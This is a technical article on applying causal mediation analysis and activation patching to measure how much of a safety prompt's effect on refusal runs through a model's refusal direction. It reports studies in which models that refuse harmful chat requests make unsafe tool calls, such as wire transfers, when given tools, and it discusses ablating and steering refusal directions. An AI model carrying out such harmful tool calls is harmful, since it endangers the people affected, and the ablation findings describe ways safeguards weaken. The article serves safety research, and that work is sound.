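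The prompt can itself create or change a confounder. Suppose it changes an early activation $R$, which affects the projection and also affects refusal by a route that bypasses the projection. Constructing $Y(1, M(0))$ then requires $R$ to have its unprompted value where it feeds the projection and its prompted value everywhere else. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call such a variable a "recanting witness" in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

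AZT, a harsh AIDS drug, illustrates the recanting witness problem. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. We can't determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, which makes it the recanting witness. We can answer the same question about painkillers for AZT's headaches, because the example assumes that headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

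Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness makes the effect impossible to calculate in general, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables. Their proof uses two models that agree in all such experiments and disagree about the effect. Adapted to a safety prompt, the pair looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ on only without the prompt | 1/3 of queries | None |
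| $R$ on only with the prompt | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $R$ on in both conditions | None | 1/3 |
| $R$ off in both conditions | None | 1/3 |

In both models, $R$ is on for a third of queries without the prompt and two thirds with it. Let the projection be high exactly when $R$ is on, and let the model refuse only if the projection is high and $R$ is also on along the other route. Refusals then rise from 33% to 67% in both models, a total effect of 33 points. Under $Y(1, M(0))$, the model refuses a query only if $R$ is on both with and without the prompt. This never happens in Model A and happens for a third of queries in Model B. The total indirect effect is therefore 67 points in A and 33 points in B, or 200% and 100% of the total effect.

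A researcher could tell these two apart by running each query with and without the safety prompt and recording $R$, which no one can do with a patient. But a transformer has many candidates for $R$. Activations in the early layers feed both the projection at layer 15 and everything perpendicular to it, and a safety prompt can change any of them. The assumption that the treatment changes no confounders is therefore likely to fail in almost any model worth studying.

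The problem doesn't arise in linear models, as Avin and colleagues note. If the prompt shifts $R$ by the same amount in every query, the value of $R$ in one condition gives its value in the other. Transformers aren't linear, so a researcher would have to show that the shift is constant for the activations in question.

### The cross-world objection

Even without a recanting witness, the mediation formula needs an assumption that connects the two conditions. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, state it separately from the others and call it the most controversial:

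$$Y(t, m) \perp M(t') \mid X, \qquad t \neq t'.$$

This is cross-world independence. For a safety prompt, it means that, given $X$, a query's projection *without* the prompt is independent of how the model would respond *with* the prompt at a chosen projection. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that separate experiments can reveal the distributions of $Y(t, m)$ and $M(t')$, and that this assumption lets a researcher combine them.

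*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows how this assumption can fail even when the others hold. In its hypothetical example, knee surgery improves quality of life partly by increasing walking speed. A gene slows walking only in people who keep their natural knee and worsens surgical scarring in people who have the surgery. Because the gene never affects both walking speed and scarring in the same group, it doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. But it links a person's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery, which the assumption rules out.

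Something similar could happen with queries framed as fiction. Without the prompt, the framing might lower the projection. With the prompt, it might make the model less likely to refuse without changing the projection. Comparing queries within either condition would not reveal a confounder.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain which assumptions experiments can test. A researcher can set both treatment and mediator at random, then compare the outcomes with those of subjects who reached the same mediator value naturally. A difference reveals ordinary confounding. In the harmfulness example, setting the projection at random would give a refusal rate of 50% at either value, compared with 70% and 30% in the recorded runs. But no such experiment can test cross-world independence, because that would require observing a person untreated,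 restoring them to their earlier state and then treating them. A language model can be restored this way, which makes the crossover experiment in the next section possible.

To see how much a violation matters, Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example under 327,680 combinations of parameters. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula's error never exceeded about 0.04 in the settings they considered plausible. An error of that size can still be large relative to the effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017.

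Andrews and Didelez defend mediation analysis. They accept that the assumption can't be tested in people, but think causal pathways are still worth studying, with researchers arguing for the assumption case by case from knowledge of the subject matter. They also note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because others, such as the absence of interaction, can replace it.

*Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects* (Lai, Yu and Huang, 2025) traces violations of cross-world independence to mediators missing from the model. It recommends including enough of them, much as researchers already include enough confounders. This advice is practical but does not cover every case. In the knee example, measuring scarring would not be enough, because the gene would still link how much a patient would scar with surgery to how fast they would walk without surgery,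 so the researcher would have to measure the gene. In a transformer, "enough mediators" could also mean a large part of the network, and the analysis would then concern many paths instead of one projection.

Nabi and Benkeser instead suppose that some baseline marker reveals what a person's mediator would be in the reference condition, such as whether an unvaccinated person would catch an infection. The crossed cell then becomes an average of ordinary controlled outcomes, one for each value of the marker. They don't claim that such markers exist in most settings, but for a language model we can easily get one by running the query without the prompt and recording $M(0)$. We still need $Y(1, m)$ for queries with $M(0) = m$, which ordinary runs show only for queries whose projection the prompt leaves unchanged.

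### Interventional effects

Other researchers avoid crossed worlds by redefining the effects. Interventional effects replace each subject's own mediator value with a random draw from the values that occur in a given condition. For a safety prompt, researchers leave the prompt out and give each query a projection drawn from those recorded with the prompt, then repeat this with projections recorded without it. The difference in refusals is the interventional indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this redefinition lets researchers keep the same formulas without assuming cross-world independence.

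An interventional effect may not describe how the prompt works. In the wrong-sign example, every query would have a 20% chance of receiving a high projection, so the interventional indirect effect would be 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.04. This is the same product that was misleading earlier, but it is correct for this effect. The interventional effect can be positive even when the prompt has no mediated effect on any query. Suppose the prompt raises the projection only in half of all queries, where the projection doesn't affect refusal, and a high projection would cause refusal only in the other half. The interventional effect is then 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25. Nabi and Benkeser warn that these effects do not necessarily represent a mechanism, and doubt that doctors would ever assign mediators at random. A developer could assign projections at random by steering, but would rarely want to give a request for a bread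 recipe the projection of a request for a bomb.

### Separable effects

The separable-effects approach divides the treatment into components instead of manipulating the mediator. Robins and colleagues give the example of a nicotine-free cigarette. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette causes them only in other ways. Smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers and every other effect of smoking, which is the crossed cell. We could predict their rate of heart attacks from existing data on smokers and non-smokers, then test the prediction in a trial of the new cigarettes.

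A safety prompt might consist of one sentence describing which requests are dangerous and another telling the model how to respond to them. Suppose the description affects refusal only by changing the projection, and the instruction affects refusal only in other ways. Then the instruction alone produces $Y(1, M(0))$, and the description alone produces $Y(0, M(1))$. The researcher runs the model with neither sentence, with each one alone, and with both.

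These runs also test the division. If it holds, adding the instruction should not change the distribution of projections, and adding the description should not change the refusal rate among similar queries with the same projection. In the harmfulness example, the formula predicts a refusal rate of 40% for the instruction alone if the researcher ignores harmfulness and 50% if they adjust for it. A single set of runs would show which is right.

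Dividing a prompt into parts doesn't require intervening on the activations, and it is much easier than dividing a cigarette. But sentences may not separate as cleanly as ingredients. An instruction to refuse "such requests" means little without the sentence describing them, and either sentence may affect the model's behavior both through the direction and in other ways. Nabi and Benkeser consider such divisions reasonable for some vaccines, whose constituents have different functions, and more contentious in other settings.

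Recanting witnesses also complicate separable effects. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that the definition of these effects depends on which component of the treatment changes the intermediate confounder. If only the description changes $R$, then $R$'s influence on refusal counts as part of the description's effect. Robins and colleagues show that if both sentences change $R$, a researcher cannot predict the effect of either sentence alone from data on the full prompt and no prompt, and would have to run the divided prompts to find out.

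### Bounds

A researcher who rejects cross-world independence can still calculate a range for the effect. For a projection that is either high or low and an answer that is either a refusal or not, the limits on the crossed cell are

$$\sum_m \max\{0,\; p_m + q_m - 1\} \;\le\; P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) \;\le\; \sum_m \min\{p_m,\; q_m\},$$

where $p_m$ is the share of unprompted runs with projection $m$ and $q_m$ is the refusal rate among prompted runs with projection $m$. The limits come from asking how much the two groups could overlap if nothing is known about the connection between them. They still assume that there is no ordinary confounding of the projection.

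In the harmfulness example, the limits are 80% and 100% for harmful queries and 0% and 20% for harmless ones. Averaging them gives a crossed cell between 40% and 60%, so the total indirect effect lies between −10 and +10 points. After adjusting for harmfulness, the data are still compatible with a mediated share from −50% to 50% of the prompt's 20-point effect. More queries would not narrow this range, because it does not come from sampling error.

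Robins and colleagues describe these bounds as sharp, meaning that no narrower range is justified. Breum and colleagues find them valid but not necessarily sharp, so a better calculation may sometimes tighten them. Also allowing for unmeasured confounding of the projection generally widens the range, and Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto warn that even the sign of the indirect effect is then unknown. A sensitivity analysis can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the strength of this confounding.

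## How patching a projection measures its share of a prompt's effect

A language model starts every run from the same state, so a researcher can record an activation, rerun the query with that activation changed, and compute the crossed cells instead of inferring them. This technique, activation patching, involves running a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with values recorded on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" shifts the answer toward "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark.

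For a safety prompt, the two inputs are the same query with and without the prompt. The researcher replaces only the activation's projection onto the refusal direction.

### The procedure

The researcher first fixes the unit direction $r$, a layer and a set of token positions, then takes each query through four runs:

1. Run the query without the safety prompt. At the chosen layer and positions, store the projection $r \cdot h$ of each activation $h$. These stored values are $M(0)$. Generate an answer and score it.
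2. Run the query with the prompt, store the projections $M(1)$, and score the answer.
3. Run the query without the prompt again. At the chosen layer and positions, replace each activation $h$ with
$$h' = h + (m' - r \cdot h)\,r,$$
where $m'$ is the projection stored at the matching position with the prompt. Let the model finish, and score the answer.
4. Run the query with the prompt again and make the same replacement, taking $m'$ from the run without the prompt.

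The formula replaces the current projection with the stored one. Since $r$ has length one, $r \cdot h' = r \cdot h + (m' - r \cdot h) = m'$. In the earlier example, the activation (5, 0) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the stored value is 1, the patch adds −2 times the direction and gives (3.8, −1.6). The new projection is 3.8 × 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.8 = 1, and the component perpendicular to the direction still has length 4. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) covers the general case of patching several directions at once.

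| Run | Projection | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | Its own | $Y(0, M(0))$ |
| Without the prompt, patched | From the run with the prompt | $Y(0, M(1))$ |
| With the prompt, patched | From the run without the prompt | $Y(1, M(0))$ |
| With the prompt | Its own | $Y(1, M(1))$ |

Comparing the two runs without the prompt gives the pure indirect effect, and comparing the two runs with the prompt gives the total indirect effect. Comparing the patched run with the prompt to the ordinary run without it gives the pure direct effect. Each query has all four outcomes, so a researcher can compute the effects for each query as well as on average.

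Interpretability researchers usually call one input "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is "denoising", and the reverse is "noising". Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives the pure indirect effect and noising gives the total indirect effect. Here, that correspondence holds only if the input with the safety prompt is the clean one. Someone who calls the plain query clean will swap the labels, so it is safer to say which run supplied the projection and which received it.

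The two ordinary runs need no patch, because setting a projection to the value it already has changes nothing. Nabi and Benkeser call this the composition property. It also gives a quick test of the code, since patching a run with its own projections must leave the answer unchanged.

### Earlier experiments of this kind

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* brought this method to language models in 2020. Vig and his co-authors gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but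 held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

They saw that researchers can observe a model's response to the same sentence under any intervention they like. This avoids the basic obstacle to causal inference in people, which is that the same person can't be observed both with and without a treatment at the same time. They found that patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads together matched the effect of patching all 144. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) have since classified interpretability research by the mediators it studies, in *The quest for the right mediator*.

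Those mediators were neurons and attention heads, but Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, patched a projection. They wanted to know why models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when they have tools, such as functions for making wire transfers or retrieving patient records. In five models, they used chat prompts to find a refusal direction. They then ran harmful requests with tools available and replaced the projection onto that direction at one layer with its value on the matching chat prompt. The treatment is the change from chat to tools, and the outcome is an unsafe tool call.

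The patch prevented 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen3-14B, 20% in Mistral-7B, 34% in Command-R-7B, 90% in Gemma-3-27B and 13% in Llama-3.1-70B. These percentages approximate the share of the total effect mediated through the projection, as measured by the total indirect effect. A model without tools can't make a tool call, so the total effect equals the rate of unsafe calls with tools. The true shares would be lower if the patch also made some safe runs unsafe, because the percentages don't account for those runs.

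Patching prevented unsafe calls mostly by stopping the model from making any call. Among the calls that the patched models still made, between 80% and 96% were unsafe. The projection's share of the effect therefore depends on the outcome chosen, since it mediated part of the effect on whether a model acted but much less of the effect on how safely it acted. The tool prompts also differed from the chat prompts in wording, so the treatment included more than the availability of tools.

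### Which tokens to patch

With a safety prompt, the researcher can patch only the tokens that both inputs contain, and adding the prompt moves those tokens to later positions. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) addresses the same problem for learned prefixes, trained vectors placed before a logic question to change the model's answer. A prefix of length $m$ shifts every later token by $m$ positions, so token $i$ in the run without the prefix matches token $i + m$ in the run with it. The prefix positions stay unpatched.

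That experiment shows how much the choice of token positions can matter. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, the researchers copied whole activations at one layer from the run without the prefix into the run with it. Copying them at every token of the original prompt undid 78.6% of the prefix's effect on the answer's score, while copying them only at the answer token undid 1.2%. Someone who patched only the answer token would have concluded that almost none of the effect passed through that layer.

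The remaining 21.4% probably came from the prefix positions. The patch had restored every other input position at that layer, but later layers could still read the prefix. The same can happen in any experiment on a safety prompt. After a patch at layer 15, for example, the query and answer tokens can still attend to the words "refuse dangerous requests" from layer 16 onward. Any effect of the information they get this way counts as part of the direct effect, even if that information then changes the projection at a later layer.

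Blocking attention to a safety prompt after the patched layer would show how much of the prompt's direct effect depends on later layers attending to it again. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of blocking, called attention knockout, on models that judge whether an image and a request are safe together. The study stopped chosen positions from attending to other chosen positions over a range of layers and measured how much of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained.

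The right position to patch also depends on the layer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built pairs of inputs that differ in one word or one small part of the image, so that nearly every position in one input has a match in the other. The changed word or image region carried the verdict in early layers, the text after it in middle layers, and the final token in later layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, patching the final token restored more than half of the verdict only from layer 45 of 64 onward. If a safety prompt works in a similar way, patching the projection at the last token in an early layer would show almost no indirect effect, because the relevant information would not have reached that token yet.

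Patching the whole residual stream at every position is uninformative because it reproduces the other run, so *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches it only at the last token before the model's choice. A projection is one number among thousands at each position, so patching it at every shared position still tests how much of the prompt's effect it carries.

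Copying everything is still useful as a check. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran models on harmful prompts, replaced all of one layer's activations at a time with those from matching harmless prompts, and measured how far each replacement moved the next-token probabilities toward those of the harmless run. In six models, late layers scored highest and the final layer scored below zero. But a complete replacement at the final layer should reproduce the harmless run's probabilities exactly and get the highest possible score. The negative scores suggest that the replacement missed something the output depends on, perhaps because the tokens did not line up. Even with that problem solved, a high score for a whole layer would not show that the refusal direction was responsible, because the replacement also changes everything else in the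 layer.

The tokens of the answer also can't be matched one to one between the two runs, because the runs soon produce different words. The simplest choice is to patch only the input tokens and let the model compute the projection normally as it writes. The text it has already written may then also mediate part of the prompt's effect.

### One layer or all of them

Later layers can change the projection after a patch at one layer. Suppose a model refuses when the projection at layer 20 exceeds 3. The layers between 10 and 20 add 1 to the projection without the safety prompt and 3 with it, because they respond to other features that the prompt changed.

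| Run | Projection at layer 10 | Projection at layer 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 1 | 2 | Complies |
| With the prompt | 3 | 6 | Refuses |
| With the prompt, layer 10 patched | 1 | 4 | Refuses |
| With the prompt, both layers patched | 1 | 2 | Complies |

The total indirect effect is zero for the projection at layer 10 and 100% of the total effect for the two projections together. Both figures are correct because they concern different mediators. Patching layer 10 tests whether the prompt's effect depends on how it has changed the projection by that layer. Patching every layer tests whether the prompt would still work if it couldn't change the projection at any layer. The claim that a prompt "works through the refusal direction" usually sounds like a claim about every layer.

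Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, draw a similar distinction for one component that feeds another. A researcher can patch the first component and either let the second recompute or clamp it at its original output. They compare this choice to the distinction between total and controlled direct effects. They also note that the researcher chooses the first component's new value, but the network's computation determines the second's. Recording the projection at later layers during a patched run is therefore useful. If the projection returns to its usual value with the prompt, a small indirect effect at the patched layer is weak evidence about the direction as a whole.

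Models can also compensate for a disturbance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables the heads that usually do a task. They cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablation had removed. Patching the projection at every layer would block compensation that runs along the refusal direction, but not compensation by other means.

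When a researcher patches the projections at all layers together, the mediator is the whole set, and the patch measures a single effect for that set. Adding up the effects of patching each layer separately would not give the same result. When Vig and colleagues patched neurons in GPT-2 small separately, the indirect effects summed to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3 on the same scale.

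### What ablation, mean shifts and steering estimate

Patching gives each query the projection it has in the other condition. Other common interventions set the projection differently and so estimate different effects.

| Intervention | Projection afterward | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The query's own value from the other condition | A pure or total indirect effect |
| Ablation to zero, with and without the prompt | 0 for every query | The controlled direct effect at zero |
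| Setting to a constant $m$, with and without the prompt | $m$ for every query | The controlled direct effect at $m$ |
| Mean shift | The current value plus or minus the prompt's average shift | The effect of giving every query the average shift |
| Steering | The current value plus a chosen amount | The effect of the projection at that strength |

Ablation usually removes more than the prompt added. If the prompt raises a query's projection from 4 to 6, patching the prompted run lowers it by 2, while ablation lowers it by 6. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places zero ablation, mean ablation and other replacements on a single scale of dose. On that scale, ablating a refusal direction in this example applies three times the relevant dose, and the multiple will vary from query to query.

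Zero is also an arbitrary value, since a projection of zero means "no refusal" only if harmless activations happen to have a projection of zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation may make an activation meaningless, and reports that ablation made one model produce nonsense. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacement with a dataset's average slightly more principled for the same reason. But using the average still gives every query the same value, so it estimates a controlled effect.

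Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

A mean shift comes closer to patching. The researcher computes how far the prompt moves the projection on average, adds that amount in runs without the prompt, and subtracts it in runs with the prompt. Goel and colleagues used this design for their clinician-written prompt. It matches patching if the prompt shifts the projection by the same amount on every query, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose a model refuses when the projection exceeds 5, and the prompt raises the projection by 4 on half of all queries and by nothing on the rest, for an average shift of 2. If the projection starts at 2 on every query, the prompt makes the model refuse half of them, but the average shift only raises the projection to 4, so the model refuses none.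 If it starts at 4 on every query, the prompt again makes the model refuse half, but the average shift raises the projection to 6, so the model refuses all of them. The true pure indirect effect is 50 percentage points in both cases, but the mean shift gives 0 in the first and 100 in the second.

Steering adds an amount that the researcher chooses. Steering a run without the prompt by the query's own shift, $M(1) - M(0)$, is the same as patching it. At any other strength, steering measures what the projection can do, which may have little to do with the prompt. Geiger and colleagues give the extreme case of an activation that has the same value for every input. Copying it from one run to another never has any effect, but steering it to a different value may still change the model's behaviour.

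Gupta and colleagues applied several of these interventions to the same direction in each model, and the results disagree:

| Model | Unsafe tool calls that patching prevented | Refusal of harmful chat requests, before and after ablation | Refusal of harmless chat requests, before and after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 78% → 94% | 0% → 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 49% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
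| Command-R-7B | 34% | 68% → 33% | 0% → 41%, with half the outputs garbled |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 66% → 100%, with an adjusted direction | 0% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 71% → 59% | 1% → 24% |

In Gemma, patching prevented nearly all unsafe calls, yet adding the direction produced almost no refusals and ablating it produced more refusals, not fewer. A researcher who used only ablation or addition would have dismissed the direction. The comparison isn't clean, because the measured outcomes differ and ablation covered every layer while patching covered one. Ablation was also very disruptive in these models. In every model except Command-R, it changed next-token predictions on harmless prompts by more than the limit Arditi and colleagues set for a usable direction.

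The steering results also don't measure how much of the change from chat to tools runs through the projection. Gupta and colleagues found no strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls without also garbling outputs or sharply reducing legitimate tool use, which is useful to know about steering as a safety measure.

### Patching as a crossover experiment

Statisticians had worked out the logic of this experiment for human subjects. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) compares several designs for cases where a researcher can manipulate the mediator.

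In the parallel design, the researcher splits the subjects into two groups, then randomizes only the treatment in one group and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. One example is a bargaining experiment in which magnetic pulses altered activity in a brain region while people decided whether to accept unfair offers. The equivalent for a language model is to record the prompt's effects on some queries and set the projection to random values on others.

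The parallel design measures the controlled effects well but doesn't show which subjects' mediators the treatment would have changed. To get the indirect effect, the researcher has to assume that the treatment and mediator don't interact in any subject. It isn't enough for the interaction to average to zero across subjects. Imai and colleagues describe a population of two equal groups where it does, and the design's formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1, the largest possible.

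Their crossover design solves this by using each subject twice. In the first period, the researcher assigns the treatment at random and records the mediator and the outcome. In the second period, each subject gets the opposite treatment, with the mediator held at its value from the first period. A subject who starts without treatment therefore supplies $Y(0,M(0))$ and then $Y(1,M(0))$. One who starts with treatment supplies $Y(1,M(1))$ and then $Y(0,M(1))$. The total indirect effect is

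$$E[\text{first outcome} \mid \text{treated first}] - E[\text{second outcome} \mid \text{untreated first}],$$

and the pure indirect effect is the average second outcome of those treated first minus the average first outcome of those untreated first. These are the same comparisons as in projection patching, except that a model can take every query through both orders.

The design assumes that the first period does not affect the outcome in the second, and that manipulating the mediator affects the outcome only through the mediator's value. Both assumptions are hard to defend when the subjects are people. For example, someone who has seen one version of a question may use it as a reference point for the next. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers a crossover design for surveys that ask people to judge hypothetical profiles, and calls it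 a strong assumption that repeating the tasks close together would not change the answers.

A language model has no such memory. If the researcher clears the context and doesn't change the weights, the second run can't depend on the first. Imai and colleagues suggest a partial test in which some subjects go through the second period without manipulation of the mediator. For a model, the researcher can repeat an ordinary run and check that it gives the same probabilities. The assumption about the manipulation itself is much harder to meet.

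### Which assumptions patching meets

The experiment removes most of the assumptions that ordinary recordings require:

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of the prompt | Met | Every query runs both with and without the prompt. |
| No confounding of the projection | Met | The researcher sets the projection and compares runs on the same query under the same prompt condition. |
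| Cross-world independence | Not needed | The researcher records a query's projection in one condition and inserts it in the other. |
| No confounder that the prompt changes | Not needed | The patch changes the projection and leaves such a variable at its value in the receiving run. |
| No carry-over | Met | The weights stay fixed and each run starts with a cleared context. |
| Positivity | Not guaranteed | The model may never combine this projection with these other activations on its own. |
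| Consistency | Not guaranteed | A projection set by hand may act differently from the same projection produced by an input. |
| One route | Not guaranteed | The projection may carry more than refusal, and refusal may depend on more than the projection. |

The earlier constructed examples show the advantage of patching. When harmfulness confounded the projection, ordinary recordings gave an indirect effect of 10 points, although the true effect was zero. Patching would leave the refusal rate with the prompt at 50%, giving the correct indirect effect of zero. In the recanting-witness example, no experiment on people could distinguish Model A from Model B. Patching the projection from the run without the prompt into the run with it would distinguish them, giving a refusal rate of 0% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

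Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the recanting witnesses in transformers to the residual stream, which carries earlier information around every component. This advantage therefore applies to any patching experiment.

Positivity violations are harder to notice in a patching experiment than in recorded data. A researcher using recorded data will notice when a combination of prompt and projection never occurs. A patched model produces an output even at a projection it would never reach with the prompt present, so the researcher has to check separately whether the combined activation resembles anything the model normally produces.

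Consistency is the condition that Imai and colleagues stress most. Without it, they say, manipulating the mediator provides no information about causal mechanisms. In the bargaining experiment, it required that people not notice the magnetic stimulation, so every subject wore the same apparatus. Patching a model may violate consistency because later layers may respond to an unusual combination of activations in ways unrelated to how the prompt normally works. Patching a run with its own projection cannot detect this, because that patch changes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes patches that produce the expected answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway.

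The last assumption is that the patched number reflects only refusal and captures all of it. A patch measures the effect that passes through that one number at the chosen layers and positions. If the number also reflects danger or topic, the indirect effect includes their influence. If refusal also depends on other directions, their contribution becomes part of the direct effect. Gupta and colleagues offer this as one reason why patching prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of their five models. The clearest case is Llama, whose refusal direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the one from chat, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Patching the chat direction may therefore have missed most of what governs refusal when Llama has tools, so its figure of 13% doesn't rule out a larger role for refusal.

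## When the direction's effect depends on the rest of the network

Patching a projection directly changes only one number. If a researcher copies the projection from a run without the safety prompt into a run with it, later layers receive that projection alongside other activations that still reflect the prompt. The projection's effect may depend on those other activations. Patching with the prompt present can therefore give very different results from patching with it absent, as experiments on attention heads show.

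### The bypass

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an attention head at layer 10 adds to a sum that already contains the earlier layers' outputs and also receives those of the other layer-10 heads. Later layers take the whole sum as input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes that carry information around a component its bypass, and point out that every head and MLP has one because of the architecture.

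A safety intervention's effect has more routes around a projection than around an attention head. These routes include the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction at each patched position, and the entire activation at every unpatched position, such as those of the safety prompt's own tokens.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that replacing the whole state at a complete cut, a set of activations that every influence of the changed input must pass through, gives exactly the total effect, because nothing can bypass the patch. Replacing only part of that state does not guarantee this result. In one of the seven models in the paper's sentiment experiment, patching the whole activation at only the adjective and verb positions restored about 120% of the total effect at layers 14 and 15, so changing the remaining positions as well must have lowered the result.

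### The curvature result

The gap between the two patches is the interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at the patched layer into the outcome, such as the model's score for a refusal. Let $\delta_M$ be the change that the new input makes to the mediator and $\delta_B$ the change it makes to the bypass. If $\Psi$ is smooth,

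$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar H \, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is an average of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$. The Hessian describes how the effect of moving in one direction changes as the activation moves in another. The average runs over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations in the four runs.

The team proves this for heads and MLPs, but the proof works whenever the mediator and the bypass add up to the activation. This is true for a projection, where $\delta_M = (M(1) - M(0))\,r$ and $\delta_B$ is the rest of the change in the activation.

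Suppose the refusal score is $p + 2q + 0.5pq$, where $p$ is the projection onto the direction and $q$ is another feature of the activation. The prompt raises $p$ from 1 to 3 and $q$ from 0 to 4. Without the prompt, patching $p$ to 3 raises the score from 1 to 3, a pure indirect effect of 2. With the prompt, patching $p$ back to 1 lowers the score from 17 to 11, a total indirect effect of 6. The difference between these effects, 4, is the interaction. It equals the change in $p$ times the coefficient of $pq$ times the change in $q$, or 2 × 0.5 × 4. If the prompt had raised $q$ by only 0.4, the interaction would have been 0.4.

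The interaction is zero if the input changes only the mediator or only the bypass. It is also zero if the two contributions add up in the outcome, as they do when the later layers act linearly over the relevant range. It can also be zero because positive and negative curvature cancel. Sources of curvature in a transformer include attention, the activation functions in its MLPs and the normalization between layers.

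Some models used to test interpretability methods have little of this curvature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very little interaction in transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into model weights. A patching method can therefore do well on those models without being tested on interactions.

### The indirect-object experiment

The main test used a small grammatical task. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The outcome is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had traced GPT-2 small's performance on this task to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has been repeated, "S-inhibition" heads use this to suppress the repeated name, and "name mover" heads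 copy the remaining name to the output.

For each prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues made a comparison prompt with three different names, so that no name repeats. They patched each head in both directions and ranked the heads by each indirect effect. The four heads below come from their results:

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
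| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |

Adding the normal output of head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) to the comparison run has a larger effect than adding any other head's. Removing that output from the normal run has little effect, because other heads in that run perform the same function. The effect of L9H6 changes sign, since adding its output to the comparison run improves the answer and so does removing it from the normal run. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern to L9H9. Adding its output doesn't help in the comparison run, where no name repeats, but the normal run depends on it.

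Such disagreements explain why the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.509, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.99 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.826 on a gender-bias task and 0.517 on a task about the year in which an event could end. The rankings were generally closer when the two prompts were more alike, which is consistent with the formula.

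That pattern also explains why direct and indirect effects nearly added up in earlier gender-bias experiments by Vig and his co-authors. They took this as support for assuming no interaction, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute it to the prompts, which were almost identical.

### What a long safety prompt changes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test safety prompts, so any conclusion about such prompts is an inference from these results. A safety prompt adds dozens or hundreds of tokens, moves the query to later positions and gives every later layer new text to attend to, so it probably changes the bypass far more than replacing one word does. In the constructed example, raising $q$ by 4 instead of 0.4 increases the total indirect effect from 2.4 to 6 but leaves the pure indirect effect at 2. Patching only the runs without the prompt would give 2 in both cases.

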